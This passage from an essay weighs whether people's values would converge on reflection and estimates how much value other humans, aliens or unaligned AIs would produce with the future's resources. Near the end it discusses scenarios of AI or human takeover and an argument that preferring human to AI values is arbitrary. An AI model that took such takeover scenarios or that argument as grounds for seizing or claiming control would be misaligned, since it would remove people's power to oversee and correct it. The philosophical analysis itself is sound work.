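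Patients may also be unsure what they want. Suppose 15% would answer differently if asked again next month. Even a surrogate who knew exactly what each patient said this month would then be wrong about next month's answer 15% of the time, so some of the surrogates' errors would come from patients changing their answers.

These studies are probably too easy in some ways, and too hard in others, as a test of how well people can predict each other's reflective values. The surrogates were predicting what someone they knew well would say now about a choice with a few options, which is easier than predicting what a stranger would value after years of thought. But decisions about ventilators and feeding tubes are hard to predict because reasonable people are torn about them. A surrogate would surely do better at predicting whether the patient wants to be in pain.

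### Letting one person stand for everyone

Some writers on AI have proposed giving a powerful AI a goal that refers to someone's reflective values. The encyclopedia entry *Indirect normativity* defines the general approach, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example by reference to what a rational agent would value in ideal conditions. The designers then don't need to know what is good, but they do need to decide whose reflection to use.

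*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) defines an AI's goal by idealising one person. Roughly, the goal is whatever a precisely specified person would write down after thinking for as long as she liked in a simulated environment, with nearly unlimited computing power. Christiano thought this was the first exact statement of a goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he didn't think it would solve the problem of controlling AI. *Indirect decision theory* similarly defines the value of a possible world as how good "I" would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection.

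One person is much easier to specify than eight billion, and using one person's values avoids having to decide how to combine conflicting wishes. One objection is that everyone else has to live with the result. Defenders can reply that the person might, on reflection, choose to give everyone a say. One AI researcher has guessed that it would make little or no difference whether an AI extrapolated his values or all of humanity's, because he cares about fairness and his wiser self would probably let everybody decide.

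If he is right about himself, his values would be a good proxy even if his tastes and ideals were very unusual, because he wouldn't act on them. The proxy then depends almost entirely on his willingness to share power, and on that willingness surviving reflection. Someone who lacked it could be a disaster, however much else they had in common with us. The evidence on projection gives some reason for caution, since someone who cares a lot about fairness is likely to overestimate how many others do.

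Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, draws on everyone from the start. An AI would work out what human beings would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes cohere and hold back where they conflict. If Anna, Ben and Cara would all want to end a disease but each would want a different kind of bliss, the AI would end the disease and leave the choice of bliss open.

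This makes convergence less important to safety, but how much the AI does still depends on it. If people's reflective values barely overlapped, the AI would do very little. A designer could let the AI act on less agreement, but it would then override more people. One worry is about minorities who think a great wrong is going unnoticed. If most people would still be content to eat shrimp after reflection, an AI that followed general human wishes would not protect the shrimp, and those who cared about them might have lost their chance to persuade anyone.

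Defenders of the proposal include all living people partly because that rule is easier to agree on than any narrower one. An AI that extrapolated only people whose names begin with a vowel would probably do much the same things, but everyone else would have reason to object. As with the urn, a random sample of 1,000 people will usually give a share within about three percentage points of the true one, so a very large group chosen by an irrelevant feature is nearly as good as everybody. A single person is too small a sample, and a laboratory's staff is unrepresentative however large it is, because people with similar training and ideals chose to join it.

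### Would extrapolated Romans agree with us?

A dispute on an online forum concerns how much it matters whose values are chosen. It began with a common warning against letting any generation fix its moral views for all time, using the example of the ancient Romans, who would have preserved slavery and gladiatorial combat. A reader asked why this would not have been a great success for a Roman who held those values.

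One contributor answered that the Roman would have made a mistake by his own standards. He said Roman values were not stable under reflection, so fixing them would be like holding a small child to his first choice of career. The contributor would have been happy to fix Rome's *extrapolated* values, since he didn't expect them to differ much from the extrapolated values of any broader group. He admitted that the argument was very loose.

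Another contributor replied that the difference between ancient Roman and modern Italian values doesn't show that any Roman would have changed his mind by reflecting, since conquest can change a people's values too. He expected people from different times and cultures to have quite different values after reflection. He also suspected that anyone who expected otherwise might be designing the method so that it always produced the views of modern Western liberals.

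The objection about history is right, and it removes the most natural evidence for the optimistic side. But it doesn't show that Romans would have kept their values if they had known the facts, since many of them had false beliefs about the gods, or about the nature of slaves and foreigners. A defender of convergence in the same debate similarly argued that a believer's ideal world differs from a secular hedonist's partly because at least one of them is wrong about what exists, and that their values might be much closer after reflection. He expected people to agree about questions such as slavery and to keep disagreeing about matters of taste, which a rich future could settle by letting everyone live as they liked.

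That would leave the Roman who knows all the facts and still admires conquest for its own sake. Like a coherent Caligula, he might give it up only if he already cared enough about something else, such as mercy. Anyone describing "the values of Rome" must also choose which Romans to count. An enslaved miner and the senator who owned him would have begun reflecting with very different values, and a method that averaged all Romans would have counted far more non-senators than any Roman government did.

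A third view was that the answer depends on what the method extrapolates. If it starts only from the mental machinery that all humans share, and improves that machinery by its own standards, Romans and modern people will get the same result. If it starts from each person's actual values, their results may well differ. On this reading, Yudkowsky's proposal is closer to the first method, and a critic objected that such a method would not produce his own reflective values in any useful sense.

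The critic has a point, because a method that discards the differences between people at the outset can't be used to find out whether those differences would have survived reflection. Anna might still accept it as a fair way to decide for everyone, as she might accept a vote that she expects to lose. But if she wants to know what Ben would value, or what a Roman would have valued, she needs a method that takes their starting points into account. No one has yet tried such a method, so the optimists and the sceptics about Rome are both extrapolating from how they expect their own values to change.

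## Estimating how well other agents would use resources

Some decisions have to be made before anyone knows how to work out what a person would value after reflection. For example, a donor considering whether to fund work to prevent human extinction has to judge how well people would use the future compared with whatever might replace them. She wants to know what share of the possible value, by the standards she would hold after reflection, would be achieved if other humans controlled the resources, and what share if aliens or artificial minds did. Any number she gives will be a guess, but she can find out which assumptions it depends on.

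### Why future agents are unlikely to want the opposite

Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider how well agents who might one day settle space would use its resources. They argue that such agents are much more likely to be indifferent to what we value than to want its opposite. They also give a reason to expect some overlap between those agents' values and ours. If future agents care about moral reflection, they will be better placed to do it than we are, because they will probably be more intelligent, understand other beings' experiences better, inherit more philosophy and have more time.

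Good conditions for reflection make two agents' values more similar only if reflection converges. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that human moral intuitions may depend so heavily on where reflection starts that later agents' preferences drift. Digital minds might drift especially fast, because they needn't share the structure of a human brain. Random drift would probably end in preferences unrelated to ours rather than opposed to them. So the argument gives us some reason to think the share is above zero, but barely helps us estimate how far above.

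Even that modest conclusion depends on side effects. Powerful agents may create sentient beings as tools, such as farm animals, insects spread to make a planet habitable, or digital minds that do work or serve as entertainment. These beings could greatly outnumber the agents who made them. If the agents don't care about these beings, their welfare is left to chance. Evolution may have made animals capable of much more intense pain than pleasure, and nobody knows what a digital mind designed for work would feel, if it felt anything.

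Brauner and Grosse-Holz think intended effects could still outweigh these side effects, because the happiness of a mind designed to be as happy as possible would far exceed the accidental suffering of a mind designed for work that used the same resources. If agents spend 99% of their resources on tools that suffer slightly, at −1 per percent of resources, and 1% on blissful minds, at +100 per percent, the total is +1. But if a tenth of that 1% goes instead to minds designed to suffer, perhaps out of sadism or to carry out a threat, and these count for −100 per percent, the total falls to −19. Whether the total is positive or negative therefore depends on quantities that nobody can measure.

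The estimate also depends on whose values we use. Some people think preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness, and for them a small amount of cruelty or neglect could outweigh a great deal of bliss. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that settling space has positive expected value on most views on which welfare matters, though not an overwhelming majority. The exceptions are views that give strong priority to suffering. Anyone with these unusual values should be careful about accepting claims about "our reflected preferences" from people who don't share them.

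They add that if humans died out, another species, extraterrestrials or an AI might settle space instead. They assume that our reflective values depend partly on human culture and the human brain, and infer that we would probably like the replacement's choices less than humanity's. A pessimist about humanity would then have less reason to welcome its extinction. This inference relies on the human-only hypothesis, or something close to it. If humans don't converge with one another either, they may have little advantage over the replacement. Someone who mainly fears suffering might still prefer some replacements, because agents with no interest in conscious beings might create fewer of them than humans would.

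### What it is worth to let later agents decide

The benefit of letting better-informed descendants decide whether to settle space is called option value. Brauner and Grosse-Holz say that to decide better than we could, our descendants would need better values or a better understanding of what settlement would involve. They would also have to act on their conclusion, perhaps against strong economic incentives, and coordinate well enough that nobody went ahead anyway. A little progress on each requirement doesn't help, because a civilisation that is almost coordinated enough to stop will still expand.

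The agents who could stop a bad future are also the ones whose futures would be least bad. Suppose a future has an even chance of being good, worth +1, or bad. A fifth of the bad futures belong to careful agents and would be worth only −0.2, and the rest belong to indifferent or malicious agents and would be worth −1. The expected value is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.2 × −0.2 + 0.8 × −1) = 0.08

It rises to 0.10 if the careful agents recognise that their future would be bad and call it off. The option then prevents a fifth of the bad futures but less than 5% of the expected harm. Brauner and Grosse-Holz built their own model, in which the future's value had a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, and the option was worth 0.07. They call this value moderate and stress how uncertain it is.

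Their calculation covers only the choice to refrain from settling space. Keeping humanity alive also leaves open many decisions about how to use the resources, and a descendant who would never give up expansion might still choose a better way to expand. Leaving all these decisions open is worth more than leaving open only the choice to refrain, but how much more depends on the same overlap of values.

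### Christiano's estimate and his discount for accidents

In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), Paul Christiano asked whether a good future would depend more on people bargaining for what they each want for themselves or on altruistic people deliberately creating it.

Christiano thinks natural selection favours patient people rather than selfish ones. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has just as much reason to survive and acquire resources as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself. Their relative success depends on how much each cares about the distant future. If two equal fortunes grow at 5% and 3% a year because one owner saves more, the first will be about 47 times as large as the second after 200 years. Christiano therefore expects the most influential values in the long run to be those of people who cared about the long run, and he thinks people's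 wishes for the far future are mostly altruistic.

A reader objected that this assumes people will soon build institutions or machines that have stable, still altruistic values and are competitive enough to survive. Christiano replied that he expected people to handle this transition, which he thought was more than 50% likely but not 90%. Forethought adds that patient people can be selfish or committed to a mistaken ideology, and that selection won't have time to work if a few early decisions settle how people use the resources.

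Christiano guessed that, if people bargain successfully, humanity's long-term interests would produce a world worse than one governed by his own values by "perhaps a factor of 10, probably not a factor of 1000". The world would then have about 10% of the value it would have under his own values, and probably more than 0.1%. He called this "only modestly" worse, though someone could accept his estimate and still consider it terrible news.

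He had another reason for optimism, based on his own values. He accepts that all his values are products of his history, but he is more willing to stand by those that come from being human than those that come from his childhood, and least willing to stand by a preference that depends on his blood sugar. He also wants to support the values of people who would support his. Both attitudes move his standard towards values he shares with others.

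The effect can be large. Suppose Anna values two goods, with square roots as in the earlier examples. She gives a weight of 0.4 to x, which everyone cares about, and 0.6 to y, which she cares about because of an inspiring teacher. Ben spends everything on x, so she captures 55% of the value. If she decides that having that teacher was an accident and halves the weight she gives to y, she captures 80% from the same spending.

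Anna has learned something, rather than just lowered her standards, if she would endorse the discount on reflection. In that case, 80% is the right answer by her reflective values and 55% was a mistake. Otherwise, 80% isn't an estimate by those values. The discount also needs a limit, because discounting every value that depends on luck would leave her with whatever most people happen to share, including their prejudices. Her concern for animals, for example, may owe as much to one teacher as her love of opera does, and she may think she was lucky to have had that teacher.

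### A worked estimate

Anna could instead estimate the share under each of the three hypotheses about convergence and weight each estimate by how likely she thinks that hypothesis is. The numbers here are invented. "Unrelated agents" are aliens or artificial minds whose values have no special connection with ours.

| Hypothesis | Credence | Share if other humans choose | Share if unrelated agents choose | Contribution to the gap |
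|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal convergence | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.020 |
| Human-only convergence | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.210 |
| No convergence | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Expected share | | 0.475 | 0.22 | 0.255 |

The expected share for other humans is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.15, or 0.475. For unrelated agents it is 0.22. Suppose Anna can either give the resources to unrelated agents for certain or take a gamble, where other humans get them if it succeeds and nobody does if it fails. She should gamble if the chance of success is above 46% (0.22/0.475).

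The human-only hypothesis accounts for 82% of the gap between the two shares, although Anna gives it a credence of only 0.3. The other hypotheses hardly distinguish between humans and unrelated agents, because under each of them, both would do well by her standards or both would do badly. In this example, the case for trusting humans therefore rests mostly on one hypothesis about how far convergence extends, rather than on how good people are.

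| Credences in universal, human-only and no convergence | Other humans | Unrelated agents | Gap | Part of the gap from the human-only case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.22 | 0.255 | 82% |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 54% |
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.605 | 0.16 | 0.445 | 94% |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.605 | 0.46 | 0.145 | 48% |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.9 | 0.215 | 0.13 | 0.085 | 41% |

Suppose two people each put 0.3 on no convergence. One puts 0.6 on convergence among humans only and 0.1 on convergence among all agents, and the other reverses those two numbers. They expect the same from other humans but disagree greatly about aliens. So if Anna wants to know whether other people would use resources well, she should estimate the total probability of both kinds of convergence. If she wants to know how much better they would do than an AI with unrelated values, she should estimate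 the probability of human-only convergence. Forethought thinks human-only convergence is less plausible than people suppose, so it would presumably expect a smaller gap between humans and such an AI.

The shares matter as much as the credences. The figure of 0.15 for humans who don't converge depends on value being fairly fragile. If Anna thought that people who disagree after reflection would still produce many familiar goods, and that these goods add up rather than multiply, she might put that share at 0.65. The expected share for humans would then be 0.725, and most of the gap would come from the no-convergence case.

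### When the hypotheses concern one's own values

The calculation treats Anna's best achievable outcome as worth 1 under every hypothesis. This is convenient but hard to justify, because each hypothesis also has implications for what she would come to value. If nearly all minds would converge, she might come to care about filling galaxies with flourishing lives. If nobody would converge, her concerns might stay closer to her current ones, which a single planet could satisfy. Getting half of the best outcome might then matter much more in one case than in the other.

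According to Forethought, William MacAskill thinks he is much more likely to have strong preferences about the whole cosmos on reflection if convergence is broad, and preferences closer to common sense if there is almost no convergence. He therefore cares more about what happens if convergence is broad.

Suppose Anna agrees and counts a given share as ten times as important under universal convergence. Her weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 become 2, 0.3 and 0.5. After she divides them by their total, the average share is 0.68 for other humans and 0.53 for unrelated agents. If she instead counts the no-convergence case as ten times as important, the averages are 0.21 and 0.12, even though her evidence about convergence is the same.

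To justify a factor of ten, she needs a unit that means the same thing under both hypotheses. She could choose something she would value in either case, such as sparing a child a day of pain, and measure everything else against it. But if her values grow in proportion to resources under one hypothesis and saturate under the other, this unit will make the first hypothesis billions of times as important, so it will determine her decision even if she thinks it very unlikely. Setting the value of the best outcome to 1 under each hypothesis prevents this, but it assumes that a perfect planet and a perfect universe would matter equally to the versions of her who wanted them. Neither method is obviously right, so an expected share is best read alongside the separate figures used to calculate it.

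The same difficulty affects Forethought's advice to act mainly as if convergence were broad. Forethought imagines someone who has a billionth of the world's power in a world with almost no convergence, and supposes that the future will achieve a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if she had all the power. By seeking power all her life, she might multiply her influence by a hundred and raise that fraction to a millionth. If instead convergence is broad, and humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and would then achieve 10% of the possible value, raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would also add a millionth. Forethought thinks a dedicated person could do better than this without seeking power.

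The comparison leaves out how likely each scenario is. Given Anna's credences, her efforts under broad convergence would have the greater expected effect only if she did at least two and a half times as well there as in the other scenario. The comparison also treats a millionth of the best future as worth the same to her in both scenarios. Forethought's conclusion may well hold after both corrections, because its estimate of what one person can do is cautious, but the corrections show how much the comparison depends on numbers that nobody can check.

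### Published guesses and what they measure

MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, given that humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. The arguments in the Forethought essay he wrote with Fin Moorhouse raised his estimate to close to 10%, and further analysis lowered it to between 5% and 10%. The estimate compares the expected future with the best feasible one, as judged by the correct moral view. It accounts for trade, threats and the chance that early decisions rule out the best outcomes, so it is not an estimate of what one randomly chosen person would do with unlimited power.

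Moorhouse offered no new figure when he answered questions about the essay series in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, but he warned against regarding a low percentage as bleak. A world with all the joy and freedom of ours and none of the harm might achieve a tiny fraction of what is possible, but its joys would be just as real. He also listed some ways a person might reasonably remain optimistic, such as trusting that whatever process guides the future will find out what is valuable, or wanting only her own neighbourhood to go well and the rest of the universe to avoid atrocities. He thinks such views are harder to defend than they first appear, but not hopeless.

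One AI researcher gave odds, which he described as off the cuff, for how good the future would be under different kinds of control. If humans never built superintelligent AI and nobody else took over, he put the odds of some kind of utopia at 60 to 13, or about 82%. Only one sixth of that probability was for a future that realised at least 95% of its potential. The rest was for a category whose lower limit was a universe full of pleasant, merely human civilisations, which he thought could be orders of magnitude worse than what people could achieve with the help of a friendly superintelligence. So although he sounds far more optimistic than MacAskill, he could report an 82% chance of utopia and MacAskill a share of a few percent even if they agreed completely about what will happen.

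The same researcher expected aliens to do much worse than unassisted humans, and a misaligned AI to do much worse than aliens. He thought evolution would probably give other species a few concerns that we would recognise, but that training an AI to be clever probably wouldn't give it any. He guessed that few misaligned AIs would be conscious. He admitted that shared concerns could make aliens more dangerous, since a species that cares about conscious experience can create torture as well as joy, but he thought the overlap would help on balance.

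| Source of the guess | What the guess compares | Implied share of value |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | The expected future, given survival, with the best feasible one | 5–10% |
| Christiano | Humanity's long-term interests, after bargaining, with his own values | About 10%, probably above 0.1% |
| A critic of Matthew Barnett | Other humans' control with control by his own reflective values | 5–20% |
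| The same critic | Unaligned AIs' control with control by his own reflective values | 1–5% |

These figures are all far lower than the 0.475 in the worked example. The people who made them mostly think that value grows in proportion to resources and that very few uses of a galaxy come close to the best one, so even someone with broadly similar values would probably miss most of the possible value. Their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because they know each other's arguments and come from a small intellectual community. Like Anna's friends, they may all be unusual in the same way.

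### Whether to trust humans more than unaligned AIs

The critic's figures come from a long exchange about Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. Barnett argues that AIs that don't share human preferences don't seem clearly bad in expectation to a total utilitarian, since under utilitarianism it doesn't matter whose preferences shape the universe as long as there is a great deal of happiness. A lot then depends on whether the AIs would be conscious or create conscious beings. They might be less likely to than humans, but they might also be more conscious than we are, or more inclined to utilitarianism, which motivates few humans.

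His critic thinks this neglects reflection. In his view, people will become much cleverer or take advice from cleverer minds, and many of the intuitions that now set them against utilitarian conclusions may turn out to be biases. He expects humans to converge more as a result, and thinks his own reflective values would belong to a cluster with a fair amount of support. He also expects nearly all the value to come from agents who deliberately try to create it. Resources devoted to producing good experiences could yield vastly more of them than economic activity does by accident, so it matters a great deal whether at least some of those in charge want to create value.

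Barnett replies that each generation dies and leaves the world to its children, whose values it can't choose. He asks why the critic, if he is content to let future humans reflect on his behalf, wouldn't let AIs do so if they would reach the same conclusions. Barnett is an antirealist who puts little weight on moral reflection, and he expects his own goals to suffer whether humans or AIs replace him. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he calls the preference for human values over AI values "largely arbitrary and baseless" from an impartial point of view.

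The comparison with children is a fair challenge to anyone who trusts humans simply because they are human, but it doesn't show that the two cases are alike. Children have the same evolved emotions as their parents, and the surveys found that by the age of seven they rank values in much the same order as adults. These are good but inconclusive reasons to expect Anna's reflective values to overlap with her grandchildren's. AIs might also acquire human concerns, for instance by learning from what people have written, but that would be a reason to trust those particular AIs, and Barnett's argument is about AIs whose values we don't know.

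Another critic argued that since we know some humans are total utilitarians, it would be surprising if a total utilitarian did better by handing the future to agents she knows nothing about. This argument is strongest if those few humans would keep some resources and use them much more productively than everyone else. Christiano thinks that explicit altruists with a hundredth of the resources would still create most of the value. To do so, they would have to create more than 99 times as much value per unit of resources as everyone else.

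Neither side has evidence that could settle how much reflection would make people's values converge. The critic said his belief in convergence rested on broad intuitions and some vague historical analysis, and that he wasn't hugely confident in it. His figures imply that other humans would use resources several times better than unaligned AIs would, which is a large absolute difference when the resources are a galaxy. But someone who gave hardly any credence to the human-only hypothesis would have little reason to accept that ratio, and would be closer to Barnett's view.

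### If one human or one AI seized power

Average humans and AIs may be a poor guide to the ones that would take control. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025), a rough research note, compares a future in which an AI takes over with one in which a person or small group uses AI to take over. Davidson expects AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected human would. He observes that the models of the time were nicer, more patient, more honest and less selfish than people. He also notes that people often profit from behaving badly, while developers can choose what an AI learns from. However, he warns that later systems will be trained more to pursue economic goals, which could make them less nice.

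An AI or a person that seized power would not be a random example of its kind. Davidson points out that if an AI has seized power, its developers probably failed to give it the values they intended, and it may want something alien. A person who has seized power is more likely than average to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous. A forum version of *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* adds that the possible values of AIs may vary much more than those of humans, so learning that a takeover has happened should lower our opinion of the AI more than it would our opinion of a person.

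Suppose we score agents by how good their values are by our standards, and the scores follow bell curves. Humans average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and AIs average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 2. If whoever takes over comes from the worst tenth of its kind, the expected score is about −1.8 for a human and −3.0 for an AI, even though AIs have the better average. But selection may be more severe for one group than for the other. If only people in the worst hundredth of humanity would seize power, while any AI in the worst half might, the expected scores are about −2.7 for a human and −1.1 for an AI.

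So the comparison depends on how each takeover would come about, and Davidson claims only that human takeover might plausibly be worse. In the discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter recalled that he and others had previously concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation. Carlsmith's point that we don't know how our neighbours would behave as dictators also applies to an AI that has only ever acted under supervision. Anna's estimate of how much value "other humans" would capture applies to a dictator only if he resembles the people she had in mind.

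### Dividing resources and trading

Dividing control among many agents can improve Anna's prospects, depending on how she values additional resources. Suppose one person in a hundred would reach her values on reflection, and that she gets nothing from what the others do. If her values are linear in resources, she is indifferent between dividing the resources equally among everyone and giving them all to someone chosen at random, since she expects 1% of the possible value either way. If value grows with the square root of resources, an equal division gives her 10% of the possible value. If a hundredth of the resources is enough to give her everything she wants, an equal division guarantees it, while choosing one person at random gives her a 1% chance of it.

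Trade can then improve on the division. Forethought describes a multimillionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He can get most of them with a small part of the world's wealth, because the collectors who own them would rather have his money. People can also trade for moral reasons, which the philosopher Toby Ord called moral trade in a 2015 article of that name. If one person hates litter and another cares about recycling, each can agree to do what the other wants, and both will think the world is better as a result.

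In one example from Forethought's essay, most people would be satisfied with a utopia of a familiar kind, while a small minority are total utilitarians, who always want more happy lives. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the minority all the other reachable galaxies. Each group would get a future very close to the best possible by its own standards, even though they disagree about what to do with nearly all the matter in the universe. Groups could also gain from trade if they cared about different places or kinds of planet, or if they differed in patience or willingness to take risks.

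Sometimes people can share the same resources. If Anna wants bliss and Ben wants wisdom, they could create beings who are both blissful and wise. Suppose that using all the resources this way would give each of them 80% of the value of their best outcome. They would both prefer this to splitting the resources in half and getting 50% each. But if the combination gave each of them only 40%, they would do better to split the resources.

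Forethought expects little gain of this kind between agents whose values are linear and concern the distant future as much as the present. Each would want the most efficient way of producing one particular thing, and a compromise between two such designs is unlikely to serve either agent well. Similar values can even make trade harder. Two people who think worship is all-important but believe in different gods want the same resources for incompatible purposes, while either could easily bargain with an environmentalist. So Anna may gain more from trading with someone indifferent to her ideals than with someone who nearly shares them, even though the second person would be the better proxy if he alone were in charge.

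What Anna could gain by trading also depends on what she has to offer. Linear values that concern the whole cosmos are rare today, and altruists are more likely than others to hold them. Forethought guesses that if one person in a thousand had the right altruistic preferences, such people would be about one in a hundred of those with roughly linear preferences, who would be their main competitors for distant galaxies. Their position might be worse later. If people bargained now, many might settle for comfort and security and give up their claims to the rest. Once everyone is extremely rich and has those things, anything they still want may be something they can never have enough of.

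The bargain also needs institutions that allow it. A majority could ban what a minority most wants to create, even if the majority would hardly notice it. Power could also become so concentrated that nobody with Anna's values has anything to trade. But advanced AI might make it easier than it is today to find good bargains and to write contracts that nobody could break.

### Threats

An agent that can bargain can also make threats. Suppose Anna cares about animals and Ben doesn't. He could threaten to mistreat a huge number of them unless she gives him some of her resources, which he will use for things she considers worthless. If she gives in, she loses the resources, and if she refuses, the animals may suffer. Either way, she would prefer that Ben had never existed. Orthogonal values can therefore lead to the outcome we would expect from anti-parallel ones, because Anna's concern for animals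 gives Ben a reason to harm them even though he has nothing against them.

Even rare threats could do great damage if suffering takes few resources to create or weighs more heavily than happiness. If agents spend 90% of the resources on things Anna values at +1 per unit and just 1% on carrying out threats that she values at −50 per unit, the total falls from 0.90 to 0.40. At 2%, it is below zero. Forethought argues that most of the moral views it considers are sensitive to such threats. A view on which nothing can compensate for terrible suffering is affected most, but even people who weigh good and bad equally could lose most of their resources to extortion, especially if their principles prevent them from making threats.

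The harm from executed threats could outweigh the gains from trade, which is one reason MacAskill's estimate isn't higher. Forethought says it hasn't studied the subject in depth and little public writing exists, partly because people worry that discussing threats makes them more likely. We therefore have almost no basis for estimating how common executed threats would be. Agents who saw that carrying out threats destroys value for everyone might agree to prohibit them, but a group that expected to profit from threats would have a reason to refuse.

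### Agents who don't act on their reflective values

All the shares in the worked example assume that agents reflect and then act on their conclusions. Suppose there is a 60% chance that other humans will do so, and that otherwise their choices give Anna a share of 0.1. Her expected share from humans then falls from 0.475 to about 0.33. If unrelated agents are just as unreliable, her expected share from them falls from 0.22 to about 0.17, and the gap shrinks from 0.255 to 0.153. Most of humans' advantage came from the chance of convergence after reflection, so that part is lost if they never reflect.

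Anna might do better than 0.1, however, if people kept their present values. If reflection drives humans apart, Ben's current values could be closer to what she wants than the values he would hold after a thousand years of thinking. She should therefore base her estimate for unreflective humans on evidence about what people value today and on what she thinks of those values.

Forethought considers the argument that selfish wants are satisfied sooner than altruistic ones, so that people with even a weak wish to do good would devote most of a vast fortune to it. Suppose Ben values each extra dollar he spends on himself in inverse proportion to how much he already spends on himself, and values every dollar he gives away as much as the millionth dollar he spends on himself. He would give nothing if he had $50,000, but if he had $1 billion, he would keep $1 million and give away the other 99.9%.

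Actual billionaires don't behave like this. Together they own about $16 trillion, which would bring in some $800 billion a year at a 5% return. Forethought estimates that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. They may be saving their money to give later, and even a billionaire is poor compared with someone who owns a galaxy. But selfish wants might never run out. A person could want more and more years of bliss, shrines to himself on every planet, or more galaxies than his rival. Devotion to an ideology he never examines could also absorb unlimited resources.

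The resources might also be used in a way that nobody chose. Competition might determine what happens even if everyone would prefer something else, or an early decision might bind later generations before they have reflected. Some ideas might become common because they spread easily, and might make the people who hold them less likely to reconsider.

Anna could still get some of what she wants as a by-product of other agents pursuing their own goals. People trying to get rich have made the world far richer than people who set out to enrich it. Almost any ambitious agent will have to acquire knowledge and build complicated things, and if Anna values knowledge for its own sake, she gains from this whatever the agent's motives are. But someone who wants books in order to learn from them will own far fewer than someone who wants as many books as possible, and an agent who needs conscious workers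 has no reason to make them happy unless happiness makes them work better. Giving unrelated agents a share of 0.1, as the worked example does when there is no convergence, relies on by-products of this kind.
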